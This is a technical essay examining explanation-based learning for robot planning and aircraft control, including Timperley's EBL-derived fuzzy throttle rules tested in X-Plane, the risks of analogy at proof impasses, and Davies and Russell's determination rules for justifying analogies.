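Recent robotics research again uses rules with explicit preconditions, usually combined with neural networks. The rules determine the next action, and the networks turn it into movements. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (Lorang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns both parts from as few as five demonstrations of a skill.

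Their system starts without a domain theory. A person demonstrates and labels short skills, such as moving one cube onto another, and indicates which before-and-after pictures show the same situation. The system links these situations into a graph. A logic solver then searches for the simplest set of preconditions and effects that would produce exactly this graph.

In a simulated version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where a larger piece may never rest on a smaller one, the system worked out correct rules and solved the puzzle reliably. Neural networks trained to imitate whole solutions failed even with 500 full demonstrations. On a simpler stacking task, the system succeeded almost every time after five demonstrations. Its failures all came from movements that didn't have the expected effect, rather than from the rules.

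The rules are correct for the situations in the graph, which the method assumes is complete and free of errors. The solver selects the simplest explanation, so it leaves out any condition that never made a difference. If every cube in the demonstrations was light enough to lift, the learned rule will not include a condition on weight. The domain theory in EBL is meant to prevent this kind of inductive leap.

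*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to EBL. Its system, BISON, receives a domain theory that lists the preconditions and effects of each action, and a function that translates the robot's observations into facts such as "the ball is on the table". BISON uses goal regression to turn each demonstration into rules about when to take each action.

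Suppose a robot picks up a ball from a table, moves to a shelf and places the ball there. BISON starts with the goal, "the ball is on the shelf", and works backward. At each action, it removes the facts that the action makes true and adds the action's preconditions:

| Action, from last to first | Conditions under which the rest of the plan works |
|---|---|
| Place the ball on the shelf | The robot holds the ball and is at the shelf |
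| Move from the table to the shelf | The robot holds the ball and is at the table |
| Pick up the ball | The ball and the robot are at the table, and the gripper is free |

BISON then replaces the ball, table and shelf with variables. Unlike in the STRIPS example of the special push, this doesn't make the rules too general, because BISON's action descriptions contain no constants. It can still learn rules that are too narrow, because when one object fills two roles in the demonstration, BISON uses the same variable for both.

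In the resulting rules, a fact missing from the robot's observations counts as unknown, not false. A rule that requires a free gripper therefore applies only if the robot has established that the gripper is free. This avoids the danger of negation as failure, where missing information makes an action more likely.

Chen and colleagues tested BISON in eight simulated environments. In four of them, objects sometimes jumped to new positions without warning. For each environment, they trained BISON on 200 demonstrations with three objects, then tested it with one to ten. It succeeded in 79% of attempts on average, with a low of 54% in one environment and a high of 99% in two others. The next best method computed a new plan whenever something unexpected happened, but it did worse in the more complex environments and could not handle environments where the robot had incomplete information. When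 the physical movements were left out, BISON's rules solved problems with 10,000 objects in under a minute.

Chen and colleagues also prove that some finite set of demonstrations is enough for BISON to learn rules that solve every problem of a certain kind, however many objects it contains. In these problems, the parts of the goal can be achieved independently and in any order, and there is a limit on how complicated each part can be. The theorem doesn't show that any particular 200 demonstrations are enough. It also assumes the domain theory is correct, so an action description with a missing precondition would produce a faulty rule, as in earlier forms of EBL.

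The theorem covers only the choice of actions. BISON carries them out with a neural network of fewer than 33,000 parameters, which is not guaranteed to work in new situations. Many of the failures occurred during execution, when the robot's movements led it into states unlike those in the demonstrations.

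## Deriving throttle rules for different aircraft from one strategy

In Timperley's plan, an EBL program on the ground derives fuzzy rules from a general strategy, and a fuzzy controller on board the aircraft carries them out. The EBL program runs on the ground because building proofs takes more computing power than an unmanned aircraft can easily spare. This also lets engineers inspect each batch of rules before loading it, so the controller need not change during a flight.

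The first fuzzy controller ran a steam engine in the 1970s, and researchers still develop fuzzy control for aircraft. Botez (2026), for example, presents an autopilot for the Cessna Citation X business jet that combines fuzzy logic with neural networks. Experts often write a fuzzy controller's rules by hand, whereas in Timperley's design they write only the strategy.

The strategy compares the aircraft's climb rate with the height it still has to gain before the next checkpoint on its route. It rates both, along with the throttle setting, on the same seven-word scale: none, tiny, small, medium, large, huge and full. If the climb rate is at or above the remaining height on this scale, the aircraft is probably climbing faster than it needs to, so the throttle should drop by one step. The strategy doesn't refer to any particular aircraft. The rest of the domain theory gives the order of the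 seven words and some rules for recognising whether the aircraft is parked, taxiing, taking off or flying.

### Turning readings into words

A fuzzy controller gives each reading a grade between 0 and 1 for each word, called its membership. Timperley spaces the words evenly between the lowest and highest values recorded for that reading. With n words, the distance between the centre of one word and the next is

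m = (max − min) / (n − 1)

A word has a membership of 1 at its own centre, k. Its membership falls to 0 at the centres of the words on either side, a and b:

μ(x) = (x − a) / (k − a) if x lies between a and k

μ(x) = (b − x) / (b − k) if x lies between k and b

The lowest and highest words keep a membership of 1 beyond the ends of the scale.

Suppose the remaining height has ranged from 0 to 600 feet. The centres of the seven words are then 100 feet apart, with medium at 300 and large at 400. A reading of 330 feet has a membership of (400 − 330) / 100 = 0.7 in medium and 0.3 in large.

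The EBL program receives only the word with the highest membership, in this case medium. When the controller acts, it uses the membership grades to combine the outputs of its rules for medium and large, giving more weight to the rule for medium. The throttle therefore changes gradually as the reading moves from one word to the next.

### What the translation leaves out

Suppose the throttle is small, the climb rate is large and the remaining height is medium. The goal concept is "reduce the throttle to N", where N is a word the program has to find. In the first example Timperley gives, the proof ends in six conditions:

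| Condition at the bottom of the proof | In the fuzzy rule? | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|
| The throttle is small | Yes | Yes |
| The climb rate is large | Yes | Yes |
| The remaining height is medium | Yes | Yes |
| Large is bigger than medium | No | No |
| Small is bigger than tiny | No | No |
| The aircraft is currently in flight | No | Yes |

The program keeps the three instrument readings and takes the new throttle setting from the goal. The result is a fuzzy rule: if the throttle is small, the climb rate is large and the remaining height is medium, set the throttle to tiny.

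Ordinary EBL would replace the words with variables and produce one rule for many combinations. Timperley translates the proof before that step, so each fuzzy rule covers a single combination of words. The program therefore builds a new proof for each combination it meets. The strategy allows the throttle to be reduced in 168 combinations, because each of the six throttle words above "none" can occur with 28 pairs in which the word for climb rate is at least as large as the word for height. Each rule is still fairly general, because a word covers a range of readings.

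Omitting the two comparisons is harmless because large is always bigger than medium, but omitting the flight condition makes the rule over-general. The expert had included the right condition in the domain theory, and the proof had used it, but the program dropped it when it rewrote the proof in a simpler language.

The omission matters most around take-off, when an aircraft is low and slow and needs its power. One of the first rules learned for a glider reduces the throttle from full to huge when the climb rate and the remaining height are both full, which could happen in a steep initial climb. Timperley therefore adds a separate switch that keeps the fuzzy controller off until EBL has recognised that the aircraft is flying. In the version of the theory used for the main tests, the reduction strategy no longer includes this condition, and only the switch enforces it. If an engineer copied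 the rules into another controller without the switch, they could apply during take-off, and the engineer couldn't tell from their wording that a condition was missing.

The switch also depends on the seven words, because one of its tests for flight is that the word for altitude is above "none". If an aircraft's recorded altitudes run from 0 to 36,000 feet, "none" is the best word for anything below 3,000 feet. For a small drone that has never flown above 120 feet, "none" is the best word only below 10 feet, so the same switch could let the controller start cutting power at 10 feet.

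### Words that change their meaning

Rescaling words such as "high" allows an old rule to suit a new engine without a new proof. Suppose engineers replace an engine with one that normally runs faster. If the words kept their old values, ordinary speeds would count as dangerously high, and a rule for slowing the engine might keep applying until the engine no longer ran properly.

Rescaling is dangerous because some limits don't change with the equipment. An aircraft 150 feet above a hill has the same room whatever its highest recorded altitude. Rescaling can also change the meaning of a rule that was suitable before. If the maximum remaining height rises from 600 to 1,200 feet, a reading of 330 feet changes from medium to small, and different throttle rules apply.

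The strategy is especially sensitive to this because it compares words from two different scales. Timperley and colleagues acknowledge that a change can be significant on an input's own scale without being significant to the relationship the domain theory describes. For example, suppose a medium remaining height is 300 feet on two aircraft, but a medium climb rate is 600 feet per minute on one and 3,000 on the other. The strategy treats the two situations as identical, although the first aircraft is 30 seconds from its target height and the second is 6 seconds from it.

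Timperley notes that the words also don't indicate where zero is. If an aircraft's climb rate has ranged from −600 to 1,200 feet per minute, "none" means descending at 600 feet per minute, and level flight counts as "small". A person reading the rule would probably assume otherwise, which weakens one of the main arguments for fuzzy rules, that an inspector can understand them.

Faulty readings can distort the scale too. To limit their effect, Timperley stores several of the highest and lowest readings and uses the average of each group as the top and bottom of the scale. In one example, the system stores ten high readings, and the first is a false value of 1,000 when the true maximum is 100. After nine readings of 100, the average is 190. If these were throttle readings on a scale starting at 0, full throttle would count as medium. The rule for a medium throttle would aim for about 63, whereas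 the correct rule, which moves the throttle from full to huge, would aim for about 83.

Later readings push the false value out, and the scale recovers. Once all the stored readings are equal, the system accepts a new one only if it is at least as high. This prevents a long period of low flying from shrinking the altitude scale. The top of the scale also doesn't drop if a worn engine can no longer reach its old maximum, although Timperley hopes rescaling will help with worn parts.

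Timperley recognises that large changes of scale could defeat a rule's purpose, and recommends setting the scales in simulation and keeping them fixed once the aircraft is in service. This stops a rule's meaning from changing in flight, but engineers who set new scales for new equipment still need to check what the old rules now mean.

### Tests on an electric glider

In an early trial, the system produced eight rules for an electric glider, the EMG-5, and four for a Boeing 747. A person flew both simulated aircraft, so the rules may have differed only because the flights differed. Timperley then ran a more controlled test in X-Plane, a flight simulator. The glider took off from Dunedin International Airport in New Zealand and flew a fixed route through five checkpoints, at 600, 1,500, 1,000, 2,000 and 2,000 feet. It flew the route 50 times without the fuzzy controller and 50 times with it.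 The system carried the rules it had learned over from each flight to the next.

The system learned 21 of the 32 rules in Timperley's table from the first two flights and the last from the 40th, although according to the accompanying text it stopped adding rules only after 44 flights. Timperley then measured the effect of the settled set of rules over another 20 flights, for a total of 64.

With the rules, the glider finished its route with more charge in its battery. Timperley graphs the savings but doesn't state their size. The results also don't show clearly whether each new rule helped. The throttle behaved quite differently from one flight to another, which Timperley takes as evidence that the controller was not optimal.

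Some of the saving came with poorer performance. The glider climbed more gradually, took longer to finish and levelled off just short of 1,500 feet on its first long climb. Each word the controller uses for remaining height covers a wide range, which may have contributed to the early levelling off. If remaining heights range from 0 to 1,500 feet, "none" is the best word for the last 125 feet, so the controller can treat a climb as finished before the glider reaches the checkpoint's height.

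Timperley therefore tested whether flying lower could explain the whole saving. The glider made another 50 flights without the fuzzy controller, with the checkpoints lowered to 500, 1,200, 750, 1,600 and 1,600 feet. Timperley compared the battery graphs and concluded that lower altitude did not appear to account for all of the saving. This check is useful but rough, because it lowered every checkpoint by 17% to 25% and did not reproduce the heights the glider had flown with the rules.

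The table of rules also shows that the glider used little of the strategy. All 32 rules use the same word for the climb rate and the remaining height. The part of the strategy for a climb rate that exceeds the remaining height produced no rules, and Timperley doesn't explain why, so the glider test gives no evidence about that part.

### The same strategy on an airliner

Timperley next applied the same domain theory to an Airbus A320 on the same route. This was a deliberately extreme change of equipment, but the airliner still had a throttle, so the theory covered it. (For equipment that the theory does not mention, the program has to use analogy.)

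Over 50 flights, the system learned 41 rules for the airliner. Timperley reports that every flight with a complete set of rules used less fuel, though the differences were small because the route was short and the aircraft carried a lot of fuel. The last two rules came from the 46th flight, so only four flights began with the complete set. Unlike the glider, the airliner made no extra flights.

Timperley attributes the larger number of rules to the airliner's surplus thrust, which made it climb harder than necessary in more situations. Differences in the flights may also have contributed. The airliner appeared to have a different autopilot, which counted a checkpoint as passed from further away, so it cut corners and flew over higher ground. The test shows that one strategy can produce two sets of rules, but doesn't establish how many of the differences between them came from the aircraft.

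On the 23rd flight, the autopilot took a significantly different route, which Timperley blames for a fuel result that did not fit the pattern. The six rules from before this flight all apply at full throttle and have the same word for the climb rate and the remaining height. The other 35 rules come from this flight or later, and all have a full climb rate.

Because "full" is the largest value, the strategy permits a throttle reduction at that climb rate whatever the remaining height. Together, the 35 rules cover every combination of a throttle setting above "none" and a remaining height from "none" to "large". If the climb rate stayed at "full", the rules could reduce the throttle step by step to "none" while the aircraft still had a "large" height to gain.

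The airliner may really have been climbing that fast. Unusual readings may instead have stretched the scale, a possibility Timperley does not discuss. If climb rates had ranged from −1,000 to 3,000 feet per minute, and some extreme readings then moved the bottom of the scale to −21,000, "full" would become the best word for any climb above 1,000 feet per minute, rather than above about 2,670. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

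Four of the 41 rules also conflict with others, because they give a different throttle setting for the same readings. In every case the climb rate is full:

| Throttle before | Remaining height | New setting one word lower | Other new settings in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Huge | Large, medium |
| Large | None | Medium | Small |
| Small | Medium | Tiny | None |

The domain theory allows the larger reductions because it defines "one smaller" as any smaller word. The program usually chooses the next word down, presumably because it tries that one first. If so, the order in which it tries words guides the search but is missing from the proof, like the preferences that Soar's learning ignored.

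The last conflicting rule cuts the power completely while the aircraft still has a medium height to gain. A controller that gave equal weight to the two rules for a small throttle would choose a setting halfway between tiny and none.

Timperley mainly used energy savings to judge whether the rules reflected the strategy. That test is unlikely to reveal the four rules that lower the throttle by more than one word, because a larger cut in power may also save energy. Checking each rule against the strategy would have revealed them immediately.

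### How the autopilot affected the results

The domain theory originally included a strategy for increasing the throttle. Timperley removed it to study reductions separately, and used an automatic throttle for the increases. This device set the throttle to 100% for a climb and 0% for a descent. During the tests, the system alternated between commands from the automatic throttle and the fuzzy controller, taking ten per second from each.

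The flights without EBL used only the automatic throttle, which mostly switched between full power and none. Much simpler changes, such as limiting the throttle to 80% in a climb, might also have saved energy. Timperley acknowledges that the experiments don't compare EBL with other techniques. The results show that rules derived by EBL can improve on a crude controller, but not that EBL is better than writing such rules by hand.

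The automatic throttle also made the rules' mistakes less dangerous, because it kept commanding full power whenever the aircraft still had height to gain, however often the fuzzy controller reduced the throttle. Timperley says that the reduction strategy needs this counteracting command to keep it from reducing the throttle too much. Without it, the airliner's rules could have reduced power in the middle of a climb.

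Every test flight followed the same route in clear weather, with only small variations in conditions such as air temperature. None included strong winds, engine failures or emergency climbs. EBL learns only from the situations it encounters, so it could not learn special rules for these cases. The rules from calm flights would still apply, though, if the readings matched. For example, a pilot might climb steeply to avoid a ridge that is missing from the flight plan. The climb rate would be large and the height remaining to the next checkpoint might be small, and the strategy reduces power when both are true.

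The safety cases that Timperley later generated for some of these rules cite the competition with the automatic throttle as the reason the aircraft can always climb. That argument would not apply to an aircraft whose automatic throttle works differently, even if the fuzzy rules were the same.

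## Using analogy when the domain theory runs out

Replacing constants with variables lets a rule cover new parts of a familiar kind. A rule that applies to any battery will still work if engineers install a larger one, as long as the program knows the new battery's maximum output. But if they replace the battery with a fuel cell, which makes electricity from hydrogen, the rule no longer applies, because "battery" is not a variable. The program reaches an impasse, a point in an explanation where no rule or fact in the domain theory applies. Ordinary EBL then goes back and tries other rules, and if none of them works, it learns nothing about the fuel cell.

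Timperley extended EBL to use analogy at this point. The program looks for a concept that fits the new part, compares it with the concept in the rule, and continues the proof as though the rule had mentioned the new concept. The domain theory does not prove that this step is justified, so it is an inductive leap. Timperley therefore allows it only when the program cannot continue deductively.

### Putting a fuel cell in a battery's place

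Timperley and colleagues use the example of a battery-powered system that engineers convert to run on a fuel cell. The program has to show that fuel cell 1 can power the airspeed indicator. Its domain theory contains three rules:

- CanSupply(x, c) if Battery(x), MaxOutput(x, m), Demand(c, d) and m > d
- Battery(x) if Limited(x, charge), Requires(x, charge), Waste(x, heat) and Produces(x, energy)
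- FuelCell(x) if Fuel(x, hydrogen), Requires(x, hydrogen), Waste(x, heat), Waste(x, water) and Produces(x, energy)

The theory also includes the facts that battery 1 is a battery and fuel cell 1 is a fuel cell. The fuel cell has a maximum output of 50. The published example doesn't give the airspeed indicator's demand, so we assume it is 20.

The goal matches the first rule if x is fuel cell 1, so the program next has to prove Battery(fuel cell 1). No fact states this. The definition of a battery doesn't help either, because nothing shows that the fuel cell holds a limited charge. This is the impasse, and the program responds in four steps:

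1. It keeps the fuel cell and leaves the concept open, looking for any statement of the form ?(fuel cell 1). FuelCell(fuel cell 1) fits this pattern. MaxOutput(fuel cell 1, 50) does not, because it has two items in its brackets.
2. It compares the definitions of a fuel cell and a battery, and discards every term that appears in only one of them.
3. If a shared term has different details in the two definitions, it replaces them with a variable.
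4. It puts FuelCell(fuel cell 1) in the proof in place of Battery(fuel cell 1), and continues.

The comparison in the second and third steps gives these results:

| Term | Battery | Fuel cell | What the program keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires | Charge | Hydrogen | Requires(x, f), for any f |
| Waste | Heat | Heat and water | Waste(x, w), for any w |
| Produces | Energy | Energy | Produces(x, energy) |
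| Limited | Charge | – | Nothing |
| Fuel | – | Hydrogen | Nothing |

The terms it keeps define a new, broader concept, a power source:

PowerSource(x) if Requires(x, f), Waste(x, w) and Produces(x, energy)

This definition serves as evidence for the substitution. FuelCell(fuel cell 1) is a known fact, so the proof can now go on to compare the output with the demand. Since 50 is more than 20, the fuel cell can supply the airspeed indicator. Generalising the proof in the usual way gives a new rule:

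CanSupply(x, c) if FuelCell(x), MaxOutput(x, m), Demand(c, d) and m > d

Timperley and colleagues say the third step is like EGGS, except that it combines two definitions instead of the steps of one proof. Their worked example and pseudocode do not entirely agree on how this step works. In the example, the fuel cell's two kinds of waste lead the program to accept any waste. Read literally, the pseudocode would keep Waste(x, heat), because heat appears in both definitions, and the resulting concept would be slightly narrower, excluding a component whose only waste is water.

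The example also shows how much the domain theory must already contain. This theory defines fuel cells and identifies one, and lacks only a strategy for using them, although Timperley presents the method as a way to handle hardware that the theory doesn't mention. Without that definition, the program would have nothing to compare and would remain at the impasse. The two definitions must also use the same vocabulary. If one expert writes that a battery *requires* charge and another that a fuel cell *consumes* hydrogen, the program will not detect the similarity. Timperley and colleagues consider a shared vocabulary a reasonable assumption, since experts in a field have to communicate with one another.

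If several concepts fit the new part, the program chooses the one that shares the most terms with the old concept. The published algorithm doesn't set a minimum, so the program chooses a lone candidate however few terms it shares. Here, the fuel cell was the only candidate.

### One substitution or a rule about every power source

The program could use the new concept more directly, by writing it into the rule:

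CanSupply(x, c) if PowerSource(x), MaxOutput(x, m), Demand(c, d) and m > d

This rule covers batteries, fuel cells and anything else that requires something, gives off waste and produces energy. An electric motor qualifies because it requires electricity, gives off heat and produces mechanical energy. If its maximum output is 500, the rule implies that the motor can power the airspeed indicator. Timperley's informal description of a source mentions electricity, but the formal definition refers only to energy.

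Timperley and colleagues chose the substitution because it applies more narrowly. Generalising the proof extends the conclusion to every fuel cell, but no further. If engineers later install a solar panel, the program will reach another impasse and have to make a new comparison. With the stored rule about power sources, the program would reach no impasse and would apply the rule to the solar panel as readily as any proved rule, although nobody had ever compared a solar panel with a battery.

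Timperley and colleagues suggest that a program could attach caveats to the broader rule, listing concepts for which it has failed. The list would exclude the motor only after someone had discovered the problem.

When Timperley's program translates a proof that relies on analogy into a fuzzy rule, it omits the terms that supported the analogy, on the assumption that they are irrelevant to the rule. The rule therefore looks exactly like one that EBL has proved, and anyone inspecting it has to go back to the explanation to find the inductive leap.

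### Switching off an idle engine

Timperley also describes an analogy that could lead to a bad conclusion. A sensor such as an airspeed indicator can be turned off when not in use to save power. An internal combustion engine has a similar definition, so the program could infer that it can also be turned off when not in use.

To see how this would happen, suppose the domain theory describes the two components like this:

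| Term | Airspeed indicator | Engine | What the program keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires | Electricity | Fuel | Requires(x, f), for any f |
| Waste | Heat | Heat | Waste(x, heat) |
| Produces | Reading | Thrust | Produces(x, p), for any p |
| MountedOn | Aircraft | Aircraft | MountedOn(x, aircraft) |

The theory has one rule about saving power:

MaySwitchOff(x) if AirspeedIndicator(x) and Idle(x)

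The aircraft is descending with its throttle closed, so the engine counts as idle. The program tries to prove that it may switch the engine off, needs AirspeedIndicator(engine 1), and reaches an impasse. It then finds Engine(engine 1), counts four shared terms and makes the substitution:

MaySwitchOff(x) if Engine(x) and Idle(x)

The rule saves the little fuel the engine would have burned while idling, but the aircraft needs thrust to level off at the bottom of its descent and stay in the air. The engine may take too long to restart or not restart at all, and if it drives the generator, the aircraft has also lost its main supply of electricity.

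According to Timperley, the program would need information about flight mechanics and engine design to work out why turning an engine off often has no benefit. The rule about sensors was missing at least two conditions: that the component restarts quickly and reliably, and that nothing else depends on it while it is idle. The expert had no reason to write them down, because the sensors the rule was meant for already meet them. The rule was correct as long as it mentioned only sensors, but replacing "airspeed indicator" with "engine" removed the only restriction that kept it to components meeting those conditions.

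The same kind of gap could affect the fuel cell. A battery can meet a sudden increase in demand almost at once, so a rule about batteries need not mention how quickly the output can rise. A fuel cell may need time for more hydrogen and air to reach it. Even if its maximum output is well above the demand, that output might not be available when the airspeed indicator or a larger load switches on.

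An impasse can also be the right result. The program could not prove that it may switch off the engine, because this was false. It could not prove that the fuel cell can supply power, because the theory was incomplete. The program cannot tell these cases apart using the domain theory, since in both it has no more rules to apply. An algorithm that responds to every impasse with an analogy will therefore sometimes supply missing knowledge and sometimes override a correct refusal.

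A record of why a rule was adopted would help to tell them apart. Derivational analogy, which Jaime Carbonell proposed in 1983, stores an earlier solution together with the reasoning behind it. When a similar problem arises, the program repeats that reasoning and changes the steps that don't suit the new problem. If the record for the sensor included "it restarts at once", the program could check this reason and find that it doesn't hold for the engine. Timperley's method changes a single concept in one line of a proof, so it needs much less stored information but gives the program no such reason to check.

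### Whether more shared terms make a better analogy

Timperley and colleagues assume that the more terms two definitions share, the closer the connection between the concepts. In these examples, the harmful analogy gets the higher score because the engine shares four terms with the airspeed indicator, while the fuel cell shares only three with the battery.

The definitions of the airspeed indicator and the engine are hypothetical, but the ease of changing the score is a weakness. An expert could replace "gives off heat" with "gets hot" and "needs cooling", and the engine would then share five terms with the sensor, even though neither component had changed. The count depends partly on how finely someone divides up the description.

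Davies and Russell's *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* uses a red robin to illustrate a more basic problem. Someone who examines one robin sees that its legs are longer than its beak and that its beak has a scratch. They can reasonably expect the next robin to have the same proportions, but not the same scratch. The two birds are equally similar whichever conclusion is drawn, so the amount of similarity cannot explain why the first conclusion is better.

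However, counting shared features still helps, because the more features two components share, the more likely they are to share the ones that matter. In *Quantitative Analysis of Analogy*, Russell (1986) calculated the probability that an analogy will succeed when nobody knows which features are relevant, assuming only that the relevant ones are somewhere in the descriptions. As a simple illustration, suppose ten features describe each component, and a rule transfers safely only if three particular features match. If the components share five features chosen at random, the chance that these include all three is 10 in 120, or about 8%. With eight shared features, it is 56 in 120, or about 47%, and with nine it is 70%.

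The calculation works only if the relevant features are among the ten. In the engine example they aren't, because neither definition includes restarting or what else depends on the component. Even if the two definitions matched perfectly, switching off the engine would be no safer.

Structure mapping, a theory of analogy developed by the psychologist Dedre Gentner, gives much more weight to connected systems of relations, such as causes and effects, than to isolated features. In the best-known example, an atom resembles the solar system because smaller bodies move around a central one, although the bodies look nothing alike. Timperley and colleagues took the mapping step of their algorithm from this theory, but they count separate terms and ignore how the terms are connected.

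Taking the connections into account would improve the comparison but not make it reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest by analogy that there might be life on Mars. Mars today matches Antarctica more systematically than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, because Mars today and Antarctica are both freezing. But freezing temperatures make life less likely, so the argument for life is weaker for present-day Mars even though the match is closer.

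The features that don't match may matter even more. Timperley's program discards them on the assumption that they have nothing to do with the similarity. Falkenhainer's (1990) program, which is based on structure mapping, instead examines the roles of unmatched items and searches for more information about them. The engine's most important feature, that it produces the aircraft's thrust, is one of the unmatched ones. Timperley's program replaces "thrust" and "reading" with a variable and doesn't use the difference again.

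According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Bartha suggests first asking what connects the shared features to the conclusion in the familiar case, and then whether the same connection could exist in the new one. If the connection is a proof, the features that matter are the ones the proof uses. This should suit EBL, which always has a proof to examine. Timperley expects EBL to help by ignoring features that are irrelevant to the example.

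In the battery example, though, the proof is too shallow to help. It goes directly from "this is a battery" to "this can supply power" and doesn't use the facts that a battery requires charge, gives off heat or produces energy. Those facts appear only in the definition of a battery, where all of them are equally necessary, so EBL has no basis for deciding which ones the conclusion depends on. A deeper theory might include the rule that a battery can supply a device because it produces electricity at the right voltage. But that theory would also cover the fuel cell, so the program would never have reached an impasse.

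### When shared features justify the conclusion

Davies and Russell look for something between these extremes, knowledge that is strong enough to justify an analogy but not strong enough to give the answer without it. Their main example is two 1982 Ford Mustangs with the same design, engine and condition. If one is worth $3,500, the other probably is too, but if one is red, the other could be any colour. This is because a car's model, age and condition *determine* its value but not its colour. Someone can know this without knowing what any particular car is worth.

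In its simplest form, a set of features P determines a property Q if

(for every x, if P(x) then Q(x)) or (for every x, if P(x) then not Q(x)).

Either every object with features P has property Q, or none does. The statement doesn't specify which, but a single example is enough to tell. If one object with P has Q, all the others with P must have it too.

Many properties have more than two possible values. For these, Davies and Russell give a general condition. Let F(x, y) mean that x has the description y, and let G(x, z) mean that x has the outcome z. Then F determines G if, for every y and z,

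if some x has F(x, y) and G(x, z), then every x that has F(x, y) also has G(x, z).

A program that has been given the features that determine an answer can choose what to compare before it looks for a similar case. Davies and Russell imagine a program that has to work out the native language of Jack, who is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe, who speaks Italian, is Italian but has the same sex and height as Jack. Jill, who speaks English, is British, female and five feet ten. If the program counted shared features, it would choose Giuseppe and conclude that Jack speaks Italian. Given the rule that nationality determines native language, it would ignore sex and height, choose Jill, and conclude that Jack speaks English.

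The example matters more here than in ordinary EBL, because the program could not have worked out Jack's language from its rules without the facts about Jill. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, later published in the philosophy journal *Dialogue*, notes that Davies and Russell's method turns analogy into pure deduction. This is an advantage for a controller because it restores EBL's conditional guarantee, which now depends on the determination rule and the facts about the example.

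### Testing the two analogies

For the fuel cell, the shared features are the three that define a power source: requiring something, giving off waste and producing energy. The program transfers the ability to supply any device whose demand is below the component's maximum output. If the features determined this ability, either everything with all three would have it or nothing with all three would. A battery has it but an electric motor doesn't, so the features don't determine it. The program's conclusion about the fuel cell may well be true, but the similarities it found don't justify it.

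The condition also fails for the engine. The airspeed indicator and the engine share all four listed features, but the controller can safely switch off only one of them, so those features don't determine whether switching off is safe.

A designer could instead begin with the property and ask what determines it. Suppose the battery and the fuel cell both deliver direct current at 28 volts and both connect to the airspeed indicator's circuit:

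| | Battery and fuel cell | Airspeed indicator and engine |
|---|---|---|
| Property to transfer | It can supply a device whose demand is below its maximum output | The controller may switch it off when it is idle |
| Features that might determine this | Type of current, voltage and connection to the device | How quickly and reliably it restarts, and what depends on it while it is idle |
| Old component | Direct current, 28 volts, connected | Restarts at once; nothing depends on it |
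| New component | Direct current, 28 volts, connected | Restarts slowly and may fail; the generator depends on it |
| Result | The features match, so the property transfers | The features differ, so the program stays at the impasse |

When the program stays at the impasse, it leaves the engine running because it has no justification for switching it off. This doesn't prove that switching it off is dangerous. The program would also leave the engine running if nobody had recorded how the engine restarts, because the program could not establish that the features match. Under Timperley's algorithm, by contrast, a short description that omits the important differences can make two components look alike.

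The designer still has to compromise when choosing features. If the designer includes how quickly a component's output can rise, the determination rule is more likely to be true, but the fuel cell may no longer match the battery. If the designer includes every possible feature, the rule will almost certainly be true but will apply only to exact copies of the old component. Davies and Russell see a similar difficulty in Carbonell's derivational analogy, which they say implicitly assumes that an exact description of a problem determines its solution. The assumption is safe, but a program can't do much with it until someone works out which less exact descriptions are enough to determine the solution.

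### Where determination rules come from

Davies and Russell argue that experts can often state what a decision depends on before they can state the rule itself. An engineer who has never seen a fuel cell could still say that restarting time matters when deciding what to switch off. Such a statement, called a determination rule, suits equipment that changes, because the engineer can write it in advance and add the details of each new component when it arrives. It can also save work. In a database of 7,500 car models with a separate rule for the value of each, a program would test an average of 3,750 rules to find the right one. With a single determination rule and a typical example of each model, it needs four steps.

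But the expert can get the determination rule wrong. Davies and Russell's rule about nationality and language makes an exception for the Swiss, but not for Canadians or Belgians. Given one Canadian who speaks French, a program using this rule would conclude that all Canadians speak French. Determination rules therefore have the same problem of endless exceptions as the rest of a domain theory. For relationships that are not strict, Davies defined a statistical counterpart of determination, uniformity, in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance* (1988).

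A program might also learn determination rules from data by checking whether components with the same features always have the same outcome. Davies and Russell considered this straightforward in principle but troublesome in practice, and experiments were still under way when they wrote. The data would have to include components that differ in the features that matter. If a controller had only ever switched off sensors that restart at once, its records would not show that restarting matters, and the first engine it encountered would fit the pattern as well as any sensor.

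## What happened when analogical rules controlled a simulated aircraft

Timperley tested the analogy method by giving a program a strategy for the throttle and having it learn rules for pitch, the up or down angle of an aircraft's nose. The domain theory contained no strategy for pitch, so every proof reached an impasse and every rule the program learned depended on analogy.

The tests used the electric glider and the route from the throttle experiments. An update to the X-Plane simulator had changed how the autopilot flew, so Timperley recorded 50 new flights without learned rules as a baseline. The glider then flew 50 times with the fuzzy controller acting ten times a second, and Timperley repeated this with the controller acting less often.

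The controller changed the autopilot's figure for the remaining height to the next checkpoint. It did not move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that tilt the nose, because the autopilot would have counteracted the movement. The automatic throttle gives full power if the height figure is positive and none if it is negative. According to *Sim/cockpit/autopilot/autopilot_state*, a page of technical documentation for the simulator, X-Plane, the autopilot mode in these tests holds a chosen speed by adjusting the pitch, so it normally lowers the nose when power is lost. The "pitch" rules could therefore change the pitch only by switching the power on or off.

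### The three substitutions

Timperley first rewrote the throttle strategy so that analogy could act on it. The earlier version named particular instruments, while the new one has variables in their place:

The rule reduces a throttle command by one word if the remaining height reading for that command is no greater than its velocity sensor reading.

If I is the throttle, the program can prove the first three conditions from its theory. The experiment instead fixed I as the remaining height, and all three failed. The program replaced the concept in each:

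| Concept in the throttle strategy | Replacement | What the program found in common | What it ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle command | Pitch command | Both control something and affect something | One provides thrust; the other tilts the aircraft |
| Velocity sensor | Climb-rate sensor | Both reflect something and respond to the throttle | One reflects motion in general; the other reflects climb |
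| Remaining height | Ground speed | Both are a change in something and respond to pitch | One change is vertical; the other is horizontal |

The first similarity is so weak that it would hold for almost any control on an aircraft, including the wheel brakes.

Timperley wrote the definitions that made these substitutions possible and used a single goal to limit the alternatives, so the test was easier than handling an unfamiliar component in service. A less carefully prepared theory could have produced worse analogies. In Timperley's example, a theory has separate strategies for increasing and reducing an output. An analogy between them could turn the conditions for an increase into conditions for a reduction, and the program might then learn to reduce the output in almost every situation.

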